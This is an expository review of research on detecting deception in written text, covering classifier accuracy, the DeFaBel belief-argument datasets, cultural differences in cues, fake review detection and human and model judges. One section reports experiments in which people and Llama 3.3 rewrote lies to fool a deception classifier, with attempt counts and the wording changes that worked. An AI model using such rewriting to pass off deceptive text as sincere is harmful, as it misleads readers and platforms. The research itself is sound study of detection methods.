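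The way researchers test a classifier also affects its score. In cross-validation, the most common method, they split one dataset into parts, train on all but one and test on the part left out, repeating this until they have tested on every part. The training data excludes the test statements but includes others from the same people or website, written under the same instructions. Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers on a separate dataset, where accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower.

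### Arguments for claims the writer didn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that earlier classifiers had succeeded largely because of how researchers gathered the data. To test this, they built DeFaBel, three collections of short arguments, and labeled each argument by whether its author believed the claim.

The researchers began with 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked 161 people in Germany what they believed about each one. They kept the 30 topics on which people disagreed most. For the first collection, 171 participants wrote arguments in German for claims the researchers had chosen, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. The participants then reported whether they believed the claims. Of the 1,031 usable texts, 62% were deceptive.

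This design had two weaknesses. Some participants probably had no firm opinion about watermelon seeds. Arguing for a claim can also persuade the person arguing, so a belief they reported afterwards might differ from the one they started with.

For the second German collection and the English one, participants saw five pairs of opposing claims and picked the claim they believed most strongly. In one pair, the claims were that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Participants confirmed their choice and gave their reasons, then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers measured their beliefs again afterwards. They had promised participants a bonus for convincing arguments and told them that the texts would appear in a public forum. After quality checks, the researchers had 968 German texts and 804 English ones, half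 of them deceptive.

In this version, each participant wrote both an honest text and a deceptive one. A classifier therefore can't succeed by telling two groups of writers apart, as it might with travelers and crowd workers. The honest and deceptive texts also covered the same topics.

Velutharambath and colleagues measured the usual cues to deception, such as word count, pronouns, emotion, vocabulary and readability, and found no statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. In four older English collections, some correlations were significant, but they were weak and inconsistent. A LIWC score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions but with deception in a collection of everyday statements and another of personal plans. Deceptive texts had more varied vocabulary in three of the older collections, although theory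 predicts the opposite.

The lack of significant correlations doesn't rule out cues of the usual strength. If the researchers tested about 100 features, a correlation in the English collection had to reach roughly 0.12 to be significant after correction for multiple tests. A cue with a g of 0.26 produces a correlation of about 0.13, so the study had little more than an even chance of detecting any one such cue. The classifiers are a better test because they can combine many weak cues.

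Velutharambath and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the features and fine-tuned BERT-type language models on the texts. They also prompted several large language models. The table gives the accuracy of two trained classifiers and two prompted models on texts about topics that weren't in the classifiers' training data.

| Collection | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned BERT-type model | Mistral 7B, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted |
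|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on disputed issues (DecOp) | 74% | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| Everyday statements | 58% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Personal plans | 62% | 70% | 57% | 55% |
| Opinions and friendships | 59% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| DeFaBel, second German version | 53% | 55% | 46% | 48% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 53% | 51% | 52% |

The test sets for the two DeFaBel rows are small, at 192 and 150 texts, so each score could easily be off by seven or eight points. Cross-validation on the larger training sets gave similar results, with every trained classifier scoring between 46% and 54%. On the first German collection, the fine-tuned model labeled every test text deceptive and scored 57% because 57% of the texts were deceptive.

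Truth bias lowered the prompted models' scores, but it doesn't explain their failure on DeFaBel. On 2,000 of the opinions in DecOp, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 10% of the deceptive texts and 1% of the honest ones. Its accuracy was only 55%, but its d′ was about 1.0 because the few texts it flagged were nearly all deceptive, so lowering its threshold would have helped. On 654 English DeFaBel texts, it flagged 12% of the deceptive texts and 13% of the honest ones. Its d′ there was about zero, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

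### Factual correctness as a substitute for honesty

The prompt stated that an author could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy, but the models often based their explanations on whether the claim was true. Velutharambath and colleagues grouped the reasons that Mistral 7B gave for its errors. In the English DeFaBel collection, Mistral wrongly flagged 72 honest texts as deceptive, citing misrepresentation of facts or science for 44 of them and misinformation for another 14. For 58 of the 72, then, the stated reason was that the text was factually wrong, even though the writer believed it.

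A model can compare a factual claim with what it learned in training, but it can't check whether the author believes the claim, because the text doesn't reveal that. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of factual text encourages models to treat plausible statements as honest. Judging honesty this way works when people lie about facts covered in the model's training, but it fails when an honest author is mistaken or a deceptive one argues for something true.

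Mistral didn't apply even this test consistently. Two of the English texts argue that the humps hold fat and two argue that they hold water, with one honest and one deceptive author on each side. Mistral classified all four as honest. One deceptive author wrote that the humps hold water and that the fat theory was a popular misconception, and Mistral's explanation was that the author had corrected a misconception. Mistral again gave its explanations after its verdicts, so they may not show what caused the verdicts.

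Mistral's explanations for accepting deceptive texts as truthful also included an honest tone, emotion and personal conviction. In DecOp and the collection of opinions and friendships, the model often treated a stated personal belief as evidence that the author held it, which would make performed sincerity easy to miss.

Velutharambath and colleagues then asked models to reason step by step before answering. The next table compares two detailed prompts, one with this instruction and one without, on the 150 English test texts.

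| Model | Called honest, no reasoning | Called honest, with reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 12% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 44% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 58% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 87% | 51% | 55% |

Mistral's truth bias turned into an equally strong lie bias, while its accuracy barely changed. The instruction may be responsible, because it required the model to start by analyzing the text for signs of deception and to include cues and contradictions in its explanation. Almost any argument contains something that looks suspicious to a reader searching for it, and a small model that has just listed several such things may be more likely to answer "deceptive". The two largest models kept their truth bias, so reasoning doesn't always lead to a lie bias.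 They were no better than the small ones at telling the texts apart.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. A more capable model couldn't rely on knowing more about camels to identify the deceptive authors in DeFaBel, because they could deceive without getting the facts about camels wrong. It would have to find signs of disbelief in the wording, and neither the trained classifiers nor the cue analysis found any.

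### Cues that reverse between cultures

Using a classifier on new people also assumes that they lie in the same way as the people in its training data. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 320 people in northwest England that casts doubt on this. Each person wrote one truthful and one deceptive statement in English. When White British and other White European participants lied about an experience, they used fewer first-person pronouns and more third-person ones, as if to distance themselves from the lie. Black African and South Asian participants did the reverse. The researchers attributed this to the difference between individualist and collectivist cultures, since people in collectivist cultures may want to distance their group from the lie. The reversal didn't appear in lies about opinions.

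A classifier trained only on the White participants would learn that using "I" less often suggests lying. The same weight would make the other participants' honest statements look more deceptive than their lies. This error would be systematic, so a larger training set from the same population wouldn't fix it.

Spanish and Romanian speakers often leave out subject pronouns, so counting "I" measures something different in those languages than in English. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research in which people speaking a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts, even when honest. Detectors that treat missing detail as a sign of lying could therefore flag these speakers more often.

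People and classifiers both become less accurate when they judge deception across cultures. In three studies that Papantoniou and colleagues list, judges were 54% to 59% accurate about members of their own culture but 49% to 51% accurate about members of another. Verónica Pérez-Rosas and Rada Mihalcea collected texts from the United States, India, Mexico and Romania, trained classifiers on one country and tested them on another. Accuracy dropped whether they translated the individual words or matched LIWC categories across languages. Papantoniou and colleagues analyzed 11 datasets from six countries and concluded that no single approach could handle all the cultures and languages. They used country as a stand-in for culture, which is crude for a place as varied as the United States or India.

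Language models don't seem to detect deceptive text reliably without being trained for it. In *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) fine-tuned small open-weight models on English texts from ten collections, then tested them in English, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Romanian. The fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones in every language, so some of what they learned from English carried over, but their lead was large only in English and Dutch. A prompted model adapted to Romanian scored 50.2% when given no examples.

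The same researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 to write honest and deceptive texts in the voices of native speakers from six countries. The deceptive texts tended to be vaguer, simpler and more positive, with few differences between countries. These patterns were much stronger than in texts by people, where most collections had no cue with even a moderate effect size. Gemma had apparently learned a general stereotype of how liars write, which exaggerates how real lies differ from honest writing.

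### A weak signal or an artifact

The 74.4% average has two main explanations. Deception may leave a real but weak trace in text, which classifiers have already largely exploited. Or classifiers may be detecting artifacts, which are differences between honest and deceptive texts that come from how researchers gathered them. When the topic and setting change, a classifier should keep most of its accuracy if the first explanation is right and lose most of it if the second is.

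The clearest tests suggest that classifiers detect artifacts of their training data more than general signs of deception. Papantoniou and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers averaged 86% accuracy when trained and tested within one domain, such as hotel reviews, book reviews or opinions about the death penalty. Accuracy fell to between 52% and 64% when they were trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined English datasets of reviews, court testimony, opinions and strategy games in *UNIDECOR*, and also found that classifiers transferred poorly between domains.

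These drops are much larger than the average loss of up to 4.7 points in the meta-analysis. The two results may be compatible, because a "different dataset" can still be similar to the training data, as when a classifier is trained on one set of hotel reviews and tested on another. The average may therefore understate how much accuracy a classifier loses on a new kind of lie.

The popular datasets make artifacts likely. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the hotel-review dataset, where a classifier can score well just by distinguishing travelers from crowd workers.

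The best evidence for a real signal is that classifiers and human checklists both reach 70% to 75% accuracy. Psychologists choose a checklist's items in advance, so it can't learn the quirks of a dataset the way a classifier can. But checklist accuracy is often inflated, which weakens this evidence. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers have often tested checklists on small samples, using the same statements to set the scoring rule and to measure its accuracy.

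Selective publication is another concern. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes simulations in which a slight preference among journals for positive results could produce the published evidence on cues, even if none of them helped people spot lies. Loconte and colleagues didn't test for publication bias, but they included preprints and every model in each report, which should reduce it.

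*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* counters that the pessimists' reanalyses rely on a database of studies almost all from 1970 to 1997, many of which concerned facial expressions, voices and emotions. Later research found valid cues in what people say, mainly when they describe events from their own lives. This is plausible, since someone recalling a real event can draw on details that a liar has to invent. It also fits the fine-tuned model's 70% accuracy on personal plans, where honest authors had a real activity to describe.

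The reply helps less with performed sincerity. Researchers have tested these cues much less often on feelings, opinions and attitudes, and an author who feigns a belief may not have to invent any events. In DeFaBel, a person who believed that camels store fat in their humps could repeat the familiar argument that they store water. Velutharambath and colleagues think persuasive writing hides deception because liars and honest debaters use the same techniques. They also caution that their participants had little to lose, and that lies with serious consequences might leave clearer traces.

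The evidence suggests that accounts of personal events carry a weak signal, but it gives little reason to expect one in arguments and professions of belief. The 74.4% average covers both kinds of text. Artifacts raise it and wrong labels lower it, so it reflects current research methods more than a limit set by language.

DecOp is the main difficulty for this conclusion. Its writers also argued for opinions they didn't hold, yet the fine-tuned model classified 78% of the texts correctly. The deceptive texts were shorter, more negative and used "I" and "we" less often. These differences could be signs of disbelief, but they could also be signs of low effort, because DecOp's instructions didn't require writers to be persuasive. DeFaBel's writers expected a bonus for convincing arguments, and their texts didn't show these differences. Effort may not be the whole explanation, because the collections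 also differ in topic and people have stronger feelings about abortion than about camels. But someone who feigns a belief to win customers or votes has a strong reason to be persuasive, so DeFaBel's near-chance results are probably the better guide to that kind of writer.

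## Lies rewritten to sound true

DeFaBel's writers tried to persuade readers, but they didn't have to get past a detector. The same is true of most lie datasets, whose participants wrote each text once and never learned how a classifier judged it. People who lie for gain can revise their text. For example, the rival's employee who complained about the kettles could ask a chatbot to make the complaint sound more genuine, and could try again if the shopping site rejected it.

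In 2026, Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, rewrite statements to reverse a classifier's verdict while keeping the meaning. Some attackers had to make a lie look truthful, and others a truth look deceptive. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

### How the attacks worked

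The statements came from Hippocorpus, a collection of stories about events in people's lives. Some participants described an event from the past six months and summarized it in a few sentences. Others received only a summary and wrote an imagined story about the event. The remembered stories count as truthful and the imagined ones as deceptive. However, Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the collection was created to compare recollection with imagination, not to study lying.

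Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on 4,542 of them. The resulting classifier correctly labeled about 78% of the other 505. For the attacks, the researchers used only the 262 stories that it had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence. This gave the attackers similar starting points, since a tiny change can flip a label assigned with only 55% confidence. Because the classifier had labeled all 262 stories correctly, the damage from the attacks should be measured from 100%, not 78%.

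Each of the 330 human participants attacked one story, and Llama carried out 330 attacks under the same instructions. Attackers saw the classifier's verdict and confidence. They had to keep the story's meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt they saw the new verdict and confidence, so they could tell whether a change had helped even if the verdict stayed the same. The attack ended when the verdict flipped or after ten attempts.

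The researchers then excluded 37 people who had failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's attacks that included a version more than 20 words too short. To check that the rewrites had kept their meaning, they had 349 independent readers rate on a five-point scale how realistically each text followed from the summary of the original story. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66, and human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues therefore removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, leaving 223 attacks by people and 278 by Llama. The check was fairly loose, because a rewrite could change any detail that the summary didn't mention.

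### Faking truth and faking deceit

| After the attacks | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier called truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier called deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 48% | 46% |
| Classifier's AUC | 0.59 | 0.77 |

People succeeded about half the time, both at making lies look truthful and at making truthful statements look like lies. Llama was far better than people at the first task but very poor at the second. When rewriting lies, it reached its best result in an average of 2.4 attempts, compared with 4.2 for people.

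Pfründer and colleagues had predicted that people would be better at making truths look deceptive, so they didn't find this half of the asymmetry by searching through the results. The exclusions can't explain it either. Even if all 70 discarded human rewrites had been failed attempts to make a truth look deceptive, people would still have succeeded about 30% of the time, seven times as often as Llama.

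The last row of the table gives AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The row looks odd next to the accuracy figures because accuracy depends only on which side of the 50% line each story falls. Llama pushed most of the lies over that line and barely changed the truths' scores, so nearly every story ended up on the truthful side, but the truths still tended to score higher.

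On average, Llama's rewrites lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label by 59 percentage points for lies and 9 points for truths. People's rewrites lowered it by 39 points for lies and 34 for truths. If the classifier had started with 90% confidence in the correct label for every story, Llama's rewrites would have left lies with a truthfulness score of 69% and truths with 81%, a gap of 12 points. People's rewrites would have left lies at 49% and truths at 56%, a gap of 7 points.

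People's attacks also reversed the order of many more pairs than Llama's did. A lie that now passes as true always ranks above a truth that now passes as a lie. Such pairs made up 27.5% of all possible pairs of a lie and a truth after people's attacks (52.7% × 52.2%), but only 3.8% after Llama's.

In signal detection terms, Llama's rewrites mostly biased the classifier toward judging stories true, while people's rewrites did more to reduce its ability to tell true stories from false ones. A website could partly correct for Llama's attacks by accepting only stories with a truthfulness score above, say, 75%. This would work less well than the experiment suggests, because each attack stopped as soon as the lie's score passed 50%, and an attacker facing a stricter threshold could keep rewriting.

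### What people and the model changed

To find out how the two kinds of attacker worked, Pfründer and colleagues compared 30 features of the stories before and after the attacks. One was a score based on reality monitoring, a theory that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times, and fewer traces of reasoning, than memories of imagined events. To calculate the score, they added up words for perception, space, motion, time and emotion, then subtracted words about thinking.

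| Average change in | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words about thinking | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.0 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +9.0 |

People changed the first two features in opposite directions depending on their goal, in line with the theory. Llama made both more typical of truthful text whatever its goal. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people can use what they know about how lies read but can't put it into words, while Llama makes general changes that signal truth. The researchers suggest that Llama's training to be helpful and honest may have left it without a good representation of deceptive writing. They didn't compare Llama with a version that lacked this training, which would test the idea.

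The conclusion about people is plausible but less secure than the asymmetry. The researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis, and the attackers' goals affected people and Llama differently on only five of the 30 features, by small amounts. People also saw the classifier's confidence after every attempt, so they may have learned what this classifier responded to rather than already known which cues suggest lying. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to test other classifiers to distinguish these explanations.

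The phrase "signals of truth" also overstates what Llama added. On average, its rewrites contained fewer words for place, motion and time than the originals, so they were no richer in the details that real memories are supposed to provide. Its reality-monitoring scores rose largely because it used more positive words and fewer words about thinking. Llama performed sincerity by making the narrator sound fonder of what happened. When it was prompted to explain how it had rewritten one story, its output described adding words such as "lovely," "savoring" and "cherished" to convey authenticity, which is consistent with the word counts.

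This didn't always work. The classifier had labeled a story about breakfast with a niece as deceptive. One person made the sentences looser and chattier, and got it classified as truthful on the first attempt. Llama's first version, which ended with the hope to "create lasting memories," was still classified as deceptive, though by a small margin.

### Whether polish hides a lie

A liar might only need to ask for a paraphrase. Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning truth or deception. This made 35.4% of the lies look true to the classifier, compared with 53.8% for Llama's first attempt to fool it. Some of the change would probably have happened with any new version, because the researchers had picked stories with extreme scores, which tend to be less extreme when measured again. Paraphrasing made fewer than 1% of the truths look deceptive.

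Ordinary polishing by a language model may therefore erase the difference a classifier relies on to detect performed sincerity. If customers tidied up their complaints with a chatbot, a classifier like this one would be unlikely to flag an honest complaint but much more likely than before to miss a dishonest one.

An earlier experiment on the same stories found a much smaller effect. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite each lie once to seem truthful to people. A fine-tuned FLAN-T5 classifier then caught 65% of the lies instead of 80%, and its overall accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases stayed at 64% accuracy.

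In their second study, Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each lie, giving it the simpler classifier's ten most important word stems and the classifier's score for that lie. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51%. When they instead told GPT-4o that human readers took detail as a sign of honesty, the classifier was still 63% accurate, but readers who rated the stories for detail couldn't separate truths from lies. Readers did slightly better than chance on the rewrites aimed at the classifier, as readers in the first study had on the original stories.

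Polishing a lie therefore hides it from a particular judge when the changes happen to affect the cues that judge uses. Llama's 90.6% also depended on having up to ten attempts and access to the classifier's confidence score. Someone posting a fake complaint might learn that a site had rejected it, but would rarely see such a score.

These classifiers may rely on features that have little to do with lying. The simpler classifier's ten stems included "ago," "year," "recent" and "last." People who have just searched their memory for an event from the past six months have more reason to mention when it happened than people working from a summary. ModernBERT may have learned similar cues, because it did poorly on other material, scoring 57% on hotel reviews, 51% on the opinions in DecOp, 56% on personal plans and 59% on trial transcripts. Llama's rewrites may therefore have erased only a difference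 between two writing tasks.

Pfründer and colleagues also tried Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as attackers, but selected Llama because it was the most effective. For lies, the classifier's confidence dropped by an average of 60 points with Llama, 46 with Gemma and 35 with Qwen. For truths, the drops were 10, 10 and 17 points, respectively. All three models were better at making lies sound true than at making truths sound deceptive, but for Qwen the difference was only about two to one. The asymmetry could shrink further with a stronger model, or with a prompt that described how deceptive writing differs from honest writing. GPT-4o's success once it had the list of word stems shows how much such information can help.

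A simple classifier could tell Llama's rewrites from the original stories with near-perfect accuracy, compared with 70% to 77% for people's rewrites. But a site that rejected every complaint polished by a chatbot would also reject honest customers who had used one to fix their grammar or write in a second language.

The experiments support a narrow version of the claim about polish: a language model can often remove the features one classifier uses to tell invented stories from remembered ones. They didn't test feigned anger, affection or beliefs. For beliefs, DeFaBel suggests that there may be no difference between feigned and sincere text to remove.

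### The search for a stylistic trace

Researchers were debating what a detector could find in the wording of a lie well before language models could rewrite one convincingly. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, compared the question to identifying authors by their style. If writers have habits that show in their writing on any topic, deception might also leave a stylistic trace across topics.

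Gröndahl and Asokan surveyed studies of experimental lies, company emails, fraudulent scientific papers, dating profiles, fake reviews and internet trolls. Across these studies, deceptive texts tended to be emotional, sound certain, lack detail and avoid the first person. The last pattern was the least consistent, with four studies linking deception to fewer first-person pronouns and five linking it to more. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that liars find a personal story harder to write because they lack first-hand knowledge, but also more attractive because they want to be believed.

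Other patterns depended on the liar's purpose or position. Deceptive dating profiles contained fewer negative words because people exaggerate their good qualities when looking for a partner, whereas other studies had linked negative words to lying. In calls with investors, deceptive chief financial officers used more words of certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more words of hesitation. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) describes a meta-analysis of 79 cues from 44 studies in which the strength of cues varied widely with the setting and the liar's motivation, and one cue indicated lying under some conditions and honesty under others.

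Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that there was no evidence that deception leaves a trace in text independent of content, and that detecting an author's intention to deceive from text alone might be impossible in principle. The first conclusion has held up well, since later classifiers have also transferred poorly between kinds of text. But a survey of past failures can't establish the second, because most of the studies searched for simple features such as word counts, and a better method might find something they missed.

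Their survey also covered the crude software then available for disguising an author's style. The most common technique translated a text into another language and back, which often failed to hide the author or damaged the meaning. An evaluator found one system's output "impossible to read or understand." By 2026, readers thought that Llama's rewrites followed from the story summaries as realistically as the originals did, so restyling a lie no longer has to make it garbled. Rewriting can still leave traces that a classifier detects, though. In a study that Gröndahl and Asokan describe, a classifier could tell which of two translation services had processed a text 91% of the time, and a simple classifier could likewise recognize Llama's rewrites.

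Gröndahl and Asokan recommended comparing what texts claim instead of how they are written. Software can check whether a comment misrepresents the news article it cites, or whether several reviews repeat the same story. The kind of rewriting that Pfründer and colleagues tested would work less well against these methods, because the attackers had to keep each story's main claims.

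## Fake product and hotel reviews

Researchers who build lie detectors have studied reviews more than any other kind of text. Loconte and colleagues examined 289 reports, of which 120 (41.5%) were about fake reviews and 46 were about accounts of past experiences. Reviews are public and plentiful, and businesses have a motive to fake them. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake.

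Known fakes are much harder to collect because the people who post them rarely admit it. Some early researchers treated duplicate reviews as fake. A duplicate is probably spam, but plagiarism software can already find it, and a careful forger writes something new.

### A dollar per review

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, avoided this problem by commissioning fake reviews. They hired 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each one the name and website of a popular Chicago hotel. They paid each worker one dollar to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department and write the realistic, favorable review their boss wanted, in the voice of a customer.

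The researchers took the genuine half of the collection from five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels. They removed reviews by first-time authors, which they thought were more likely to be fake, and chose 400 of the rest to match the fake reviews in length.

Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews and were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time. All three tended to judge reviews truthful, and one labeled fewer than 12% of them deceptive. A classifier that counted only parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, scored 73.0%. The best classifier, which combined LIWC categories with single words and pairs of neighboring words, scored 89.8% on hotels that weren't in its training data. Progress since then has been small. In 2025, Miah and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 reached 92.3% on an enlarged version of the collection.

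The best classifier associated "Chicago," "luxury," "vacation" and "my husband" with fake reviews, and "bathroom," "floor," "small" and "location" with genuine ones. Ott and colleagues suggest that liars find it hard to invent a place's layout and mention themselves more often to sound as if they had been there. Both ideas are plausible, but someone who has seen only a hotel's website would have trouble describing the bathroom even in an honest text. The classifier also treated parentheses and dollar signs as marks of a genuine review, which may reflect the writing habits of TripAdvisor users more than honesty.

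These scores may not reflect dishonesty alone, because the two groups of writers also came from different websites and only one group had visited the hotels.

### Honesty, ownership and source

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much differences other than deception help classifiers detect fake reviews. They recruited people through the research-participant website Prolific to write about smartphones. Some owned the phone they reviewed, and wrote either an honest review or one that contradicted their real opinion. Others wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews with the same ratings, of the same phones where possible, and trained classifiers to distinguish between different pairs of groups.

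| How the fake and honest reviews differed | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60% | 70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66% | 74% |
| Honesty and source | 87% | 84% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% | 87–88% |

The source of the reviews mattered most. A classifier could tell honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews about as well as it could tell fake Prolific reviews from honest Amazon ones, so the dishonesty seems to have added almost nothing to its accuracy. One possible reason, according to Soldner and colleagues, is that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake too.

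These results are for phone reviews, so they don't show exactly how much of the 89.8% for hotel reviews came from the source. But Ott and colleagues' collection combines all three differences, and the best score on it is close to the one in the last row of the table.

Fake reviews that researchers commission may also differ from those for sale. Soldner and colleagues describe a study that compared crowd workers' fake book reviews with fake Amazon reviews that journalists had exposed. The two kinds differed, but they weren't always about the same books.

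The gap between 60% and 90% accuracy is very large in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, in line with the British estimate. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of each class catches 90 fakes and wrongly flags 90 honest reviews. One that correctly labels 60% of each class catches 60 fakes and wrongly flags 360 honest reviews, so only one flag in seven is correct.

### Three meanings of "fake"

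People call a review fake for at least three reasons: the author never used the product, someone paid the author, or a machine wrote the text. These often occur together, but not always.

Suppose an honest customer types "both lids cracked, emailed 3 times no answer, dont buy" and asks a chatbot to turn this into a proper review. The chatbot could easily return something like the complaint about the kettles. A detector of machine-written text would be right to flag it, because a machine wrote nearly every sentence. But the customer owned both kettles and nobody paid for the review, so a shopping site that deleted it as fake would be removing an honest complaint.

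| Review | Author used the product | Payment or other stake | Machine wrote the text | Performed sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer types an honest complaint | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer has a chatbot polish an honest complaint | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Customer gets a free kettle and praises it sincerely | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Customer praises a disappointing kettle for a refund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
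| Rival's employee types a complaint about a kettle they never used | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival's employee has a chatbot write the complaint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column of the table depends on whether the author believes what the review expresses, and no single middle column predicts it. The phone owners who lied for Soldner and colleagues, for example, had used the product and typed the text themselves. Soldner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a classifier had some success telling honest reviews from fakes by people who didn't know the product, but performed at chance when the liars did know it.

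Studies of "fake reviews" can measure quite different abilities. Ott and colleagues collected fakes from people who had never stayed at the hotel. In many newer studies, including the one by Meng and colleagues, "fake" means written by a language model. A detector that is excellent at one of these tasks could be useless at the other.

A person may write a review and have a model reword it. *PeerReveal* (2026), which concerns reviews of research papers, treats such text as a separate class from text that a model generated. Its detector looks at how the claims in a review relate to each other, since a model that only polishes the language should leave the reviewer's judgments in place.

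### People and models judge machine-written reviews

Meng and colleagues ran three studies on reviews of home and kitchen products. They first analyzed genuine Amazon reviews, which averaged about 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then prompted OpenAI's o1 model to write reviews with a casual tone, varied lengths, occasional capitals for emphasis, and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The final set had 25 of these reviews and 25 from Amazon.

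In the first study, 288 adults in the United Kingdom saw all 50 reviews next to information about the products, and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 65.8% of the genuine reviews and 64.2% of the fakes to be written by a person, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Neither familiarity with language models nor confidence made a significant difference. Younger participants did slightly better.

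The second study gave the same task to seven models, three times per review. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "genuine" or "fake" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of genuine or fake reviews that it identified.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision, "genuine" | Recall, genuine | Precision, "fake" | Recall, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.8% | 50.6% | 65.8% | 51.2% | 35.8% |
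| ChatGPT-o1 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | none flagged | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 49.6% | 89.3% | 46.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 48.1% | 84.0% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 48.0% | 48.5% | 86.7% | 37.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% | 46.2% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |

The accuracies for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma don't quite match their recall figures, which imply accuracies of about 35% and 43%. With either set of accuracies, no model beat the human average. The model o1 had perfect precision because it flagged only one review in 150 verdicts, and that flag was correct.

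Meng and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a "veracity bias," their term for truth bias. Most of the models fit this description, but DeepSeek-R1 called only 54% of the reviews genuine. The bias also doesn't explain why all five models that flagged more than one review as fake flagged a larger share of the genuine reviews than of the fakes. Together, the seven models labeled genuine reviews fake 17% of the time and fake reviews fake 9% of the time. The models may have detected real differences between the two groups but mistaken signs of genuine reviews for signs of fakes. With only 25 reviews in each group, though, a few unusual ones could have caused much of the gap.

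The small set also limits the human result. The 288 participants provide a precise estimate of how hard these 50 reviews were, but the fakes all came from one model and one carefully designed prompt. The researchers also assumed that the Amazon reviews were genuine. If people had faked one in ten of them, two or three fakes would have been counted as real.

All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4o at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a document, so they might recognize o1's reviews much more often. However, most of the product reviews in this set are only a few sentences long, which gives a judge little evidence.

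### Suspicion of praise and trust in length

In the third study, Meng and colleagues looked for features that made reviews easy or hard to classify. Star rating mattered most for people. As the rating rose, fewer people accepted a genuine review (a correlation of −0.72) and more people caught a fake one (0.75). The researchers call this a "scepticism bias" against reviews that seem too good to be true. The same bias left people poor at catching fake negative reviews.

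A high rating made people more suspicious of both genuine and fake reviews, so it shifted their bias without helping them tell the two apart. In this set, genuine reviews had slightly higher ratings, averaging 4.4 stars against 3.9 for fakes. Suspicion of high ratings may be more useful on real shopping sites, where the British study found that most fakes were positive.

An older result seems to conflict with this. Papantoniou and colleagues report that people were slightly better at judging negative hotel reviews (61%) than positive ones (57%) in the enlarged version of Ott and colleagues' collection. But workers wrote those fakes for a dollar each, and people may find their invented complaints easier to spot than those a model wrote to imitate Amazon customers.

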